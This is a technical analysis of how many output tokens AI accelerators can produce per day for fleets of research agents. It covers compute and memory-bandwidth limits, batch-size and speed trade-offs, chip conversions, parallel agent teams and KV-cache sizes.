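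However, operators have reasons to use the savings for higher reasoning settings, more reviewing agents and longer projects that no earlier model could finish. T × R, about 2 million output tokens per researcher-day at the central values, is probably falling for any fixed kind of work, while the average across everything agents do could stay level or rise. A covert project that wanted to match what a laboratory's staff does today would benefit from the fall, but one trying to keep up with a laboratory that is giving its agents harder work might not.

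## How many tokens can one accelerator produce?

The number of chips needed to generate 2 million tokens per researcher-day depends on Q, the number of tokens one accelerator produces per day. Q varies with model size, text length and software quality, so a data sheet can't list a single value for it. But we can calculate two upper limits on Q from a few of the chip's specifications.

### The two limits

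To process a token, a model multiplies the numbers that represent the token by its parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about two operations per parameter. Epoch AI uses the same rule. Many large models are mixtures of experts (MoE), which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters a token passes through, the active ones, count towards the arithmetic:

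**computing limit = chip speed ÷ (2 × active parameters)**

The other limit comes from memory. An accelerator's processor can hold only a tiny part of the model's weights, so it has to fetch them from memory on every pass through the model. For every token it writes, it also has to fetch the whole KV cache, which stores two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for each earlier token. Later tokens use these lists to look back at earlier ones, and storing them saves agents from processing their history again at every turn.

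Serving software usually runs many requests through the model together. The number of requests is the batch size. The chip fetches the weights once for the whole batch, but each request has a KV cache of its own:

**memory limit = memory bandwidth ÷ (weights ÷ batch size + KV cache of one request)**

Weights and cache are in bytes here. Whichever limit is lower is the one that matters.

### A reference model

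OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models, so the examples from here on are based on Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active (Mistral, 2026). The reference model uses the rounded figures of 1 trillion and 50 billion. It may be small for a frontier model, since Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters.

At two operations per active parameter, the reference model needs 100 billion operations per token. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its computing limit is about 19,800 tokens a second, or 1.7 billion a day. AI 2027 puts the B200, a current Nvidia chip from the generation after the H100, at 2.5 times the H100's speed, which gives a computing limit of about 50,000 tokens a second, or 4.3 billion a day.

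Those limits alone would let a single H100 supply over 800 researcher-equivalents at 2 million tokens each, but memory makes that impossible.

### Why reading is limited by arithmetic and writing by memory

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the input all at once, and in decode they generate the output one token at a time. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), prefill mainly needs computing speed and decode mainly needs memory.

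At one byte per parameter, the reference model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100s to hold them. Servers usually have eight chips, so suppose it runs on 16. Together they can read 53.6 terabytes a second from memory.

Now suppose an agent opens a 10,000-token file. The chips read all the weights once, which takes 19 milliseconds, and use them for all 10,000 tokens. The arithmetic takes 32 milliseconds even at peak speed, and real chips run well below their peak, so computing is the slower part.

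When the agent then writes one token, the chips take about 0.9 milliseconds to fetch the 50 gigabytes of active weights and 0.003 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

Larger batches help, but less than one might expect with a mixture of experts, because different requests need different experts and a large batch needs nearly all of them. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes 128 experts, with each token using four of them plus a shared one. If the choices were random, a batch of 107 requests would use about 97% of the experts on each pass. The chips would then read close to 1,000 gigabytes of weights per pass instead of 50, although all 107 requests would share them.

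The caches also have to fit in whatever memory the weights leave free, and this limits the batch size. The size of a cache depends on the model's design and the length of the text. For illustration, assume 50 kilobytes per token, so an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens has a cache of 5 gigabytes. The memory limits for the reference model are then:

| Chips running one copy | Total memory | Requests that fit | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per chip per day |
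|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 56 | 147 | 13 million |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | 312 | 408 | 35 million |
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | 107 | 558 | 48 million |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | 414 | 1,079 | 93 million |

These limits are 46 to 135 times lower than the computing limits. When memory is full, each pass reads all of it. Both chips can do that about 42 times a second, so every request gets about 42 tokens a second in all four rows.

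Doubling the number of H100s from 16 to 32 nearly triples the output of each chip. The weights still take up 1,000 gigabytes, so almost all of the additional memory goes to requests. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) likewise finds that the output of each server rises as more servers share one copy of DeepSeek's model. The gain shrinks as the group grows. An H100's memory can hold at most 16 caches of 5 gigabytes each, which would limit its output to about 670 tokens a second.

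### What DeepSeek's servers produced

Few companies disclose how many tokens their chips produce. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published figures for one day of serving its V3 and R1 models, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints. Over the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same 8-bit computing speed. The servers received 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of which were already cached on disk, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

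That works out to about 93 million output tokens per chip per day, counting the chips that only read input. This is more than four times the 20 million in the opening example, but the conditions were much easier. The average history behind each output token was 4,989 tokens long, whereas the coding agents that SemiAnalysis recorded had a median input of 142,000 tokens per turn.

DeepSeek also reported about 73,700 input tokens a second for each server doing prefill and 14,800 output tokens a second for each server doing decode. Dividing the day's totals by these rates gives about 96 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, which add up to the reported average. Prefill took about two fifths of the hardware, even with more than half of the input cached.

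V3 and R1 have 37 billion active parameters, so a token takes 74 billion operations, two per parameter. By this count, the prefill servers used about 15% of their peak speed on the 266 billion input tokens that were not in the cache, and the decode servers used about 7% of theirs on the output. The fleet as a whole used about 10%.

This share of peak speed is called utilization. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% in its estimate of OpenAI's capacity. DeepSeek's 10% falls within that range but doesn't independently confirm it, because Epoch AI based the range partly on its own estimate for R1. Epoch AI also notes that long contexts lower utilization, because memory bandwidth then limits decoding. For agents, the memory limits in the table above correspond to between 0.7% and 2.2% of peak speed, well below Epoch AI's range. Applying 5% to an H100 running the reference model would give 86 million tokens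 a day, more than twice what even the group of 32 could generate with 100,000-token histories.

DeepSeek's decode servers did not reach their memory bandwidth limit either. Users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, and an H800 can read its entire memory about twice in the time each token takes. Generating a token requires reading the memory at most once, so DeepSeek used at most about half of the bandwidth.

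Agents reuse far more of their input than DeepSeek's users did. In SemiAnalysis' recordings, up to 99.2% of the input in a median turn could come from the cache, leaving roughly 1,100 new tokens to process for every 444 the agent writes. At DeepSeek's 15% prefill utilization, an H100 running the reference model would need about 0.4 seconds to process those 1,100 tokens, compared with 1 to 3 seconds to write the 444. If the cache were lost, processing all 142,000 input tokens again would take about 48 seconds. A value of Q for agents therefore holds only if the cache nearly always works.

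### What current benchmarks show

SemiAnalysis runs public tests of current chips on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · Chip 对比* gives 9,507 tokens a second for each GB300, a chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72, with inputs of 8,000 tokens, outputs of 1,000, and a speed of 71 tokens a second for each user. The count appears to include input. If so, only a ninth of it is output, about 1,060 tokens a second or 91 million a day. DeepSeek achieved almost the same output on the H800, but with a much smaller model and less than a third of the speed per user.

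The benchmark built from recorded coding sessions is closer to what a fleet of research agents would do. SemiAnalysis reports 67,911 tokens a second for each GB300 in this test, at 78 tokens a second per user, and 36,512 for each of AMD's MI355X chips. The GB300's rate is seven times its rate in the fixed-length test at a similar speed per user, which makes sense only if the count includes cached input that the chip barely processes.

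Most of those tokens are not output. If output made up the same share as in the median turn (444 of about 142,000 tokens), a GB300 would produce about 210 output tokens a second, or 18 million a day, and an MI355X about 10 million a day. These estimates are fragile because the ratio of two medians can differ a good deal from the ratio of the totals. In the finance study by Gao and Xiao, output was about 1% of all tokens, which would raise the GB300's figure to 60 million a day.

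Spheron's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs NVIDIA B300 and B200 for LLM Inference* (2026) lists a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second for the B300, the chip in the GB300. That is 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth. Dividing the GB300 range of 18 to 60 million tokens by 2.4 gives about 8 to 25 million tokens per H100 per day. The theoretical limits for the reference model were 13 million on 16 H100s and 35 million on 32, so the measured and calculated ranges overlap.

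For agents with histories of around 100,000 tokens, 20 million output tokens per H100 per day remains a reasonable central value for Q, with a plausible range of about 7 to 35 million. Shorter histories could raise Q to several times this value, as in DeepSeek's figure of 93 million.

### Why fleets fall short, and what a private one escapes

Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* attributes the gap between theory and real deployments to networking delays, hardware failures and uneven workloads. A private fleet that runs only research agents would avoid some of these losses.

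Uneven demand matters most to companies that serve the public. DeepSeek's service needed 278 servers at its peak but only 226.75 on average, and at night DeepSeek moved the spare ones to research and training. A company with no other work for them would have got about 18% less from each chip. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes a much bigger loss. It halves its starting figure of 3,000 tokens a second for a server with eight H200s (H100s with more memory), because commercial services keep capacity in reserve for peaks. It gives no source for either number. A private fleet could avoid nearly all of this loss by working through a queue of tasks day and night.

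Serving people also reduces output per chip because customers want quick answers, and faster answers require smaller batches. In the fixed-length test on the GB300, raising the speed per user from 71 to 187 tokens a second cut output per chip from 9,507 to 502. A research project could accept slower agents and wait longer for each result.

Very fast settings also run into delays that have little to do with bandwidth. SemiAnalysis calculates that a server with eight B200s could in theory write 3,047 tokens a second for a single user of GLM-5, a Chinese model, stored in 4 bits. In 8 bits the chips read twice as much, so the limit is about 1,500. The fastest ordinary software in SemiAnalysis' data reached 136 in 8 bits, and TileRT, a program written specially for speed, reached 494. Ordinary serving software starts thousands of small programs on the chip one after another, and at such speeds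 the chip spends much of its time starting and coordinating them. Large batches spread that overhead over many requests, so a fleet that puts total output ahead of speed for each user loses much less time to it.

Even in a private fleet, chips must exchange intermediate results on every pass, because the reference model is too big for any one chip in the table, and they may have to wait for each other. Adding chips to a group frees up memory for caches but also adds communication, so the gains in the table above are upper limits. Servers in private fleets also break down, and a small fleet loses a larger share of its output when one does.

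Software can matter more than any of these. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold performance improvement in 26 days for DeepSeek V4. A fleet estimate based on Q measured on release day could therefore have been a hundred times too large. A gain of that size is better evidence of a poor starting point than of further gains to come, because the memory limit does not change unless the model or its cache gets smaller.

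### Converting between chips

Decode depends on memory bandwidth and prefill on computing speed, so a chip can be worth a different number of H100s for each. AI 2027 therefore measures the chips that run research agents by bandwidth instead of speed. It counts 3.6 terabytes a second as one H100, halfway between the bandwidths of two versions of the chip. The table below uses the server version's 3.35 terabytes a second.

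Huawei's Ascend 950 shows the difference best because it comes in two versions, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. According to Spheron, which cites a Huawei presentation, the 950DT has 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which suggests about 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑V4 Inference Cost Showdown* gives 1,000 trillion for the 950PR. Spheron lists the 950PR's bandwidth as 1.4 terabytes a second, while *DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950* lists it as 1.6.

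| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Memory | H100e by speed | H100e by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 2,000 trillion | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB | 1 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 5,000 trillion | 8 TB/s | 192 GB | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 trillion | 1.4 to 1.6 TB/s | 128 GB | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
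| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 1,000 trillion | 4 TB/s | 144 GB | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The B200 counts as nearly the same number of H100e by computing speed as by memory bandwidth, but Huawei's 950DT counts as 2.4 times as many by bandwidth. About 200 950DTs would equal 100 H100s in speed and about 240 in memory bandwidth. On paper, a group of 16 running the reference model with 5-gigabyte caches could write 452 tokens a second per chip, slightly more than each H100 in the group of 32. These estimates rely on Huawei's own specifications, and the software for its chips may reach a smaller share of their rated performance than Nvidia's does.

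Older chips cause a different problem. According to BestHub, the Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and has no 8-bit mode. An 8-bit model would have to run at the 16-bit speed, so by Epoch AI's definition the chip is worth 0.4 H100e. By total processing performance, which multiplies speed by bit length, it is worth 0.8. BestHub is not a strong source, because its prefill speeds for the H100 and the two Huawei chips are almost exactly proportional to the chips' peak speeds, which suggests that someone calculated them instead of measuring them.

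Bandwidth can also be a misleading measure if a chip has very little memory. The WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate made by Cerebras, reads 21,000 terabytes a second, as much as about 6,300 H100s. But it holds only 44 gigabytes, so storing the reference model's weights at one byte per parameter would take 23 chips, not counting caches.

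## Is it better to run many slow agents or fewer fast ones?

The central estimate of 20 million output tokens per H100 per day assumes the operator accepts slow agents. Making each agent write faster means each chip produces fewer tokens, so the same work takes more chips. Whether the speed is worth using more chips depends on how much research benefits from it.

### How batch size trades output for speed

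The chips generate one token for every agent in the batch on each pass through the model, so an agent's speed in tokens per second equals the number of passes per second. The chips' total output is that speed times the batch size. Each additional agent makes the pass a little longer because the chips have another cache to read, but they read the weights only once per pass, however many agents there are. A larger batch therefore yields more tokens per chip but slows each agent down.

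The table below compares different numbers of agents running the reference model on 32 H100s, where each agent has a 100,000-token history and a 5-gigabyte cache. The memory holds at most 312 agents, and the lower rows show the results of running fewer. The figures are upper limits because they count only the time spent reading memory.

| Agents in the batch | Data read per pass | Tokens per second for each agent | Tokens per chip per day |
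|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 2,560 GB | 42 | 35 million |
| 100 | 1,460 GB | 73 | 20 million |
| 32 | 805 GB | 133 | 12 million |
| 8 | 280 GB | 384 | 8 million |
| 1 | 55 GB | 1,950 | 5 million |

Going from 312 agents to 32 makes each agent about three times as fast and cuts each chip's output to a third. The loss would be larger for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, a small batch needs fewer of the experts, so the chips read fewer parameters.

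Batches can also be too large. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that for short texts the best batch size is the one at which reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic. Beyond that size, extra requests slow down the whole batch without reducing the chip time per token. For a model that uses all its parameters for each token, stored in 8 bits on H100s, the paper's formula gives about 295 requests. The reference model uses only a twentieth of its parameters for each token, so the two times would be equal only at about 6,000 requests. The agents' caches fill the memory well before the batch reaches that size.

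### Spreading the model over more chips

An operator can also speed agents up by giving each copy of the model more chips. Sixty-four chips read the same data in half the time that 32 take. But each chip holds only a slice of the model, so the chips have to exchange intermediate results several times in each layer, and those exchanges don't speed up in proportion. Doubling the chips therefore makes each agent less than twice as fast and lowers the output per chip.

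Much of this analysis goes back to *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), which describes running PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on 64 of the company's TPU v4 chips. With small batches, the system wrote a token every 29 milliseconds, or about 34 a second. With large batches, it reached 73% of the chips' peak speed, though on work that was nearly all input (1,984 input tokens for every 64 output tokens). In the simplest way of dividing a model among chips, communication time stays the same however many chips share the work. In a better one, it falls with the square root of the number of chips, so using four times as many chips cuts the time for memory reads and arithmetic to a quarter, but communication time only to half.

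Erdil adds the delay that comes with every message, however short. He assumes about one microsecond between neighboring chips and four exchanges per layer. For a model with L layers on n chips, with a batch no larger than the best one, this gives:

**time per token = L × 4 × 2 µs × (√n − 1) + weights ÷ (n × memory bandwidth)**

Adding chips shrinks the second term and increases the first, so at some point more chips make the model slower. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, stored in 16 bits, the formula gives a maximum of about 236 tokens a second, on 26 H100s. At that speed, the chips spend about 60% of each pass waiting for messages. In general, Erdil finds that the fastest possible setting costs roughly three times as much per token as the cheapest.

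The same delay affects the bottom of the table most. If the reference model has 60 layers, the messages add about 2.2 milliseconds to each pass on 32 chips. With 312 agents, a pass already takes 24 milliseconds, so each agent slows only from 42 to 38 tokens a second. A lone agent slows from 1,950 tokens a second to about 360, which cuts output per chip from 5 million tokens a day to 1 million.

The trade-off measured in SemiAnalysis' fixed-length test is steeper still. Raising the speed per user 2.6-fold, to 187 tokens a second, cut the GB300's output by a factor of 19. The formula with the message delay predicts only about a fourfold loss for a similar increase in speed on the reference model. Two settings in a single test don't establish a general curve, and the software for the faster one may be poorly tuned, but an operator who wants nearly 200 tokens a second per agent should plan for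 many times more chips than at the slower speed.

### AI 2027's two extremes

AI 2027 works through the trade-off for 1,000 inference chips of a kind it forecasts a leading AI company will design for itself by 2027. Together they match 100,000 H100s in computing speed and 200,000 in memory bandwidth. Each has 17.8 terabytes of memory and reads 720 terabytes a second. The agents' model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each.

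At one extreme, every chip runs its own copy of the model. After the weights and a reserve of 1.8 terabytes, 11 terabytes remain for caches, enough for 440 agents with 20,000-token histories. Each pass reads 16 terabytes, so a chip can make 45 passes a second, and the pool runs 440,000 agents at 45 tokens a second each. At the other extreme, ten chips share one copy of the model and serve only ten agents. Each pass reads 5.3 terabytes at ten times the bandwidth, so each agent gets 1,350 tokens a second, but the pool runs only 1,000 agents. The 1,350 figure is optimistic because it assumes that communication among the ten chips causes no delay.

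The batch of 440 depends on an assumption, given in an endnote, that grouped-query attention makes each cache ten times smaller by having several of the model's parallel lookups share one set of keys and values. The forecast's model has 250 layers, each with its own key and value for every token, and each key or value is 50,000 numbers long, at half a byte per number. Without the reduction, a 20,000-token history would need 20,000 × 250 × 2 × 50,000 × 0.5 bytes, or 250 gigabytes, and only 44 such caches would fit into 11 terabytes. With it, each cache takes 25 gigabytes, so 440 fit.

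| Setting | Cache per agent | Agents in the pool | Tokens per second for each agent | Tokens per second for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many slow agents | 25 GB | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Few fast agents | 25 GB | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |
| Many slow agents, no compression | 250 GB | 44,000 | 45 | 2 million |
| Few fast agents, no compression | 250 GB | 1,000 | 960 | 0.96 million |

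With the compressed cache, running agents 30 times as fast reduces the pool's total output by about 93%. Without compression, running them 21 times as fast cuts it by only about half, because large caches reduce the output of big batches far more than that of small ones.

### What more agents are worth

Growth economists use an exponent to capture the penalty for adding researchers, who duplicate some of each other's work and have to wait for steps that others must finish first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the equation

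**growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)**

S is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. α is a constant, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. At λ = ¾, the value used there, twice as many researchers make 1.68 times the progress, and ten times as many make 5.6 times the progress.

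Making agents faster avoids this penalty. If every agent worked twice as fast and the experiments kept up, the project would reach each result in half the time. Progress would then be proportional to speed × (number of agents)^λ, which lets us compare AI 2027's extremes.

Whether many slow agents or fewer fast ones are better depends on the endnote's tenfold cache compression. With compression and λ = ¾, having 440 times as many agents is worth a factor of 96 and a 30-fold gain in speed is worth 30, so the slow agents come out ahead by a factor of about 3.2. They stay ahead as long as λ is above 0.56. Without compression, having 44 times as many agents is worth a factor of 17 and the extra speed is worth 21, so the fast agents come out about 25% ahead.

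Estimates of λ also disagree. Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates for three subfields of AI research and get 1.40. This would mean there is no penalty for working in parallel, so many slow agents would be clearly better with or without compression. But an exponent above 1 implies that every added researcher makes the others more productive, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated effort that Chan and colleagues themselves describe. The estimates they average measure research labor by the number of published authors and cover years when computing power also grew quickly, so some of the progress credited to extra researchers may have come from extra chips.

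### A ceiling on parallel work

If λ is constant, enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

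He therefore proposes that effective research effort at any moment is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and recombining their work. He calls the latter parallelization technology, and one of his examples is the software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project. Once a project reaches the limit set by this technology, adding more agents doesn't help until the tools improve.

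Trammell sees two bottlenecks in AI research. One is that some calculations in training runs and other experiments have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only technical advances, such as faster chips, shorten each one. The other is coordination, since a million agents are useful only if they make different plans and learn from each other's results. Agents have an advantage over people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and logs without any training, but they also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with a Bohr could have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred Einsteins.

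Trammell mainly asks whether automated research would keep accelerating itself. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation may raise the growth rate without runaway acceleration.

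He gives no figure for the ceiling, and he thinks a shortage of research effort has usually limited progress more in the past. A frontier laboratory already keeps thousands of people busy, so a fleet doing the work of that many people is probably below the ceiling, but one of several hundred thousand agents could be far above it. He notes that hardly anyone has studied the question, and he suggests giving the same well-defined problem to ever larger groups of agents and measuring how progress scales.

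### What teams of agents achieved

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to that experiment with up to 100 agents in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 12 tasks that a program could score, including machine learning, formal proofs and writing fast GPU code. Agents worked for 12 hours on most tasks, and only the best result counted. Some agents worked alone and others in teams that shared a message board.

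Adding more agents that worked alone soon stopped helping much. With 50 agents, the best result reached 81% to 100% of the improvement achieved with 100. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. Using ten times as many agents therefore raises the expected best score by less than one standard deviation. By contrast, a team of ten scored on average 0.5 to 4.4 standard deviations above a single agent, depending on the task.

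With 100 agents to spend, ten teams of ten beat 100 solitary agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average score was 27% higher. Two of the tasks show how the result depends on team size:

| Organization of 100 agents | Classifying nodes in a graph (0 to 100) | Speed of a GPU program (calls per millisecond) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents working alone | 81.5 | 11.8 |
| 20 teams of 5 | 77.6 | 13.9 |
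| 10 teams of 10 | 95.1 | 16.5 |
| 2 teams of 50 | 100.0 | 14.5 |

Wang and colleagues found that ten teams of ten agents scored 8% to 30% higher than a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they compared the two. Growing a single team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score on all four. Members copied each other's best solutions, which helped a small team but made a large one converge on a single approach. The message board may also have held back the largest teams, because its index listed only the newest and unread posts. Teams with a manager did worse than teams without one on the three tasks where both were tested, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

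The study also compared running agents for longer with running more of them. On the graph task, an agent's average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The better of two independent six-hour agents, which together use as many agent-hours as one twelve-hour agent, averaged 57.6. An agent writing twice as fast could do roughly twelve hours of work in six, so on this task doubling the number of agents raised the score far more than doubling their speed would have. This is only one task, and the agents had been told to plan for twelve hours, so they might have paced themselves differently over six.

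Wang and colleagues' setup suits problems with an automatic score. Without one, somebody would have to pick the best of ten results, and R would have to cover that checking. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams of ten led at every budget on only three of eight tasks.

Coordination can also cut duplicated work. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), nine agents shared a log of all experiments, including a list of dead ends, and criticized each other's proposals before running them. In a test where agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, the nine agents reached a target in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. The nine agents presumably wrote more tokens per experiment, so the saving was mainly in experiment time.

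Wang and colleagues ran about ten agents on every four H200s, or 2.5 agents per chip, so that no team had to wait for the model. In theory, 32 H100s could serve almost ten agents per chip with the reference model, even though it is 37 times as large. Using the study's ratio to plan a fleet would therefore greatly overstate the number of chips needed.

### Agents that wait gain little from speed

Faster writing shortens only the time agents spend writing. The research agents in Gao and Xiao's finance study were active for about 7 of a typical run's 22.4 hours. Even if they had written instantly, a run would still have taken over 15 hours, so faster writing could have made it at most about 1.5 times as fast.

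Making agents faster can help even less when tests are slow. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents wrote software to map underground structures from gravity measurements. The scoring program could take up to six hours to evaluate a submission and accepted one at most every 36 minutes, so an agent could submit at most about 20 times in 12 hours, however fast it wrote. When 100 agents worked on the GPU program together, they needed 40 H200s to run the model and another 100 H100s to time their programs. If experiments use most of the hardware, chips that would make agents faster might be more useful for running experiments.

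While some agents wait, the chips can generate text for others, though the waiting agents' caches must still be stored somewhere. A large population of slow agents therefore suits research with many pauses.

At 2 million tokens per researcher-day, matching a staff of 1,000 takes about 23,000 tokens a second. The finance agents averaged 16 tokens a second each, including pauses. At that rate, the fleet would need about 1,450 agents. Since that is not many more than the number of people it replaces, the fleet should lose about as much to duplicated effort as the laboratory does, or somewhat more if identical agents keep having the same ideas. A project that wanted to outpace the laboratory would have more reason to pay for faster agents, because at λ = ¾, ten times as many slow agents would bring only 5.6 times the progress.

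## What do long contexts cost in memory?

Running many slow agents works only if their histories fit in the chips' memory. The examples so far assume 100,000 tokens of history and 50 kilobytes of cache per token, or 5 gigabytes per agent. Real histories can be several times longer or shorter, and models differ widely in how much cache they store per token.

An agent's history grows at every step because the language model has no other memory of the task. In *DualPath*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded coding agents that called the model an average of 157 times per session and added about 429 tokens each time. At that rate, a session's history reaches about 67,000 tokens by the end and averages about half that, close to the 32,700 they measured. Harder tasks produce longer histories. In *Contexture*, Hong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long programming and command-line tasks,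 and the longest tenth of sessions passed 100,000 tokens in some setups and 228,000 in others.

The chip has to fetch the whole KV cache for every token it writes, because the attention step in each layer compares the newest token with the keys of all earlier tokens and blends their values according to how well the keys match. *MosaicKV* (2026) reports that attention takes 84.7% of the time between tokens when the history is 128,000 tokens, and 97.9% when it is 1 million.

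### The size of a cache

The memory that one agent's history needs is

**KV cache = layers × stored values per layer × bytes per value × tokens**

Each layer runs several lookups in parallel, called heads. In the usual design, a layer stores one key and one value for each token in every head that has its own keys and values (*MCF*, 2026). A common configuration has eight such heads, with keys and values 128 numbers long, so each layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token.

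DeepSeek-V3 stores less per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives its cache as 70.272 kilobytes per token with 16-bit values. The model has 61 layers, so each layer stores 576 values per token (61 × 576 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes). With 8-bit values the cache would take about 35 kilobytes per token, so the 50 kilobytes assumed for the reference model lies between the two.

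V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H100s. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 457 for caches:

| History per agent | Cache per agent | Agents that fit on eight H200s | Most output tokens per chip per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 1.4 GB | 325 | 120 million |
| 200,000 tokens | 14 GB | 32 | 12 million |
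| 500,000 tokens | 35 GB | 13 | 5 million |

The rows with longer histories assume a version of V3 that accepts them. The last column gives the memory limit, assuming the chips read everything in their memory on each pass. A batch of 13 agents would need only some of V3's experts, so its actual limit could be 50% higher.

Making the histories 25 times longer cuts the number of agents that fit by a factor of 25, and output falls by the same factor. The reference model's output also falls in proportion to history length. If Q is 20 million tokens per H100 per day with 100,000-token histories, it should be about 10 million with 200,000-token histories and 4 million with 500,000-token histories.

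### What happens without the cache

In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours improving a small language model. They called Claude 8,243 times and read 4.5 billion tokens from the cache, averaging about 546,000 per call. They added 29.8 million new input tokens, about 3,600 per call, so more than 99% of the input came from the cache and did not have to be reprocessed.

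Suppose the agents had used the reference model on H100s running at 15% of peak speed, as DeepSeek's servers did when processing input. Processing the new tokens would have taken one chip about 2.8 hours. Reprocessing the 4.5 billion cached tokens would have taken about 420 hours, and more in practice, because attention needs extra arithmetic as histories grow.

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude's cache, but at V3's 70 kilobytes per token, 546,000 tokens would take 38 gigabytes. The four agents would need about 150 gigabytes, nearly the memory of two H100s. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for training and evaluation jobs to finish, and their caches would have sat unused in memory during that time.

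### Storing less for each token

Developers can design a model to need a smaller cache. In grouped-query attention, which AI 2027 assumes, heads share keys and values. Latent attention, which V3 uses, stores one short compressed list of numbers per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for every head. With the common grouped-query configuration, V3's 61 layers would need 250 kilobytes per token, 3.6 times as much as they need with latent attention. *FengHuang* (2025) puts the saving from latent attention at up to tenfold compared with attention in which heads share nothing.

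Zhao and colleagues also list 516 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1 405B, a grouped-query model from Meta. One agent with a 200,000-token history would need 103 gigabytes on that model, more than an H100 holds. But V3 and Llama also differ in size and training data, so comparing them isn't enough to tell how either kind of attention affects quality. Operators can't add latent attention to a finished model, because the compression has to be trained with the rest of the model.

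DeepSeek's next generation goes further by merging cache entries, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). About half of V4-Pro's layers merge the entries of every four tokens into one, and an index picks the 1,024 merged entries most relevant to the token being written. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the merged entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

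At 1 million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is 10% of the size of its predecessor V3.2's and about 2% of what the common grouped configuration would need. At roughly 5 kilobytes per token, a 500,000-token history would take about 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 35 gigabytes for V3. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them stored in 4 bits, so they need at least 800 gigabytes. Eight H200s would have room left for up to 130 agents with 500,000-token histories, ten times as many as with V3. The chips also read less per token, because half of the layers scan an index and fetch only the selected entries.

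Compressing the cache caused no obvious loss of quality. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, V4-Pro scored 51.5 before its final training stages, compared with 40.2 for V3.2. It scored lower than V3.2 on one coding test (59.2 against 63.9) and higher on another. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and V4-Pro is also larger and learned from newer data, so a V4 with an uncompressed cache might have done better.

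Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a running summary of fixed size. Zhao and colleagues call it promising but don't measure it. Both models that Hong and colleagues tested combine linear attention layers with ordinary ones, and the ordinary layers still filled the chips' memory.

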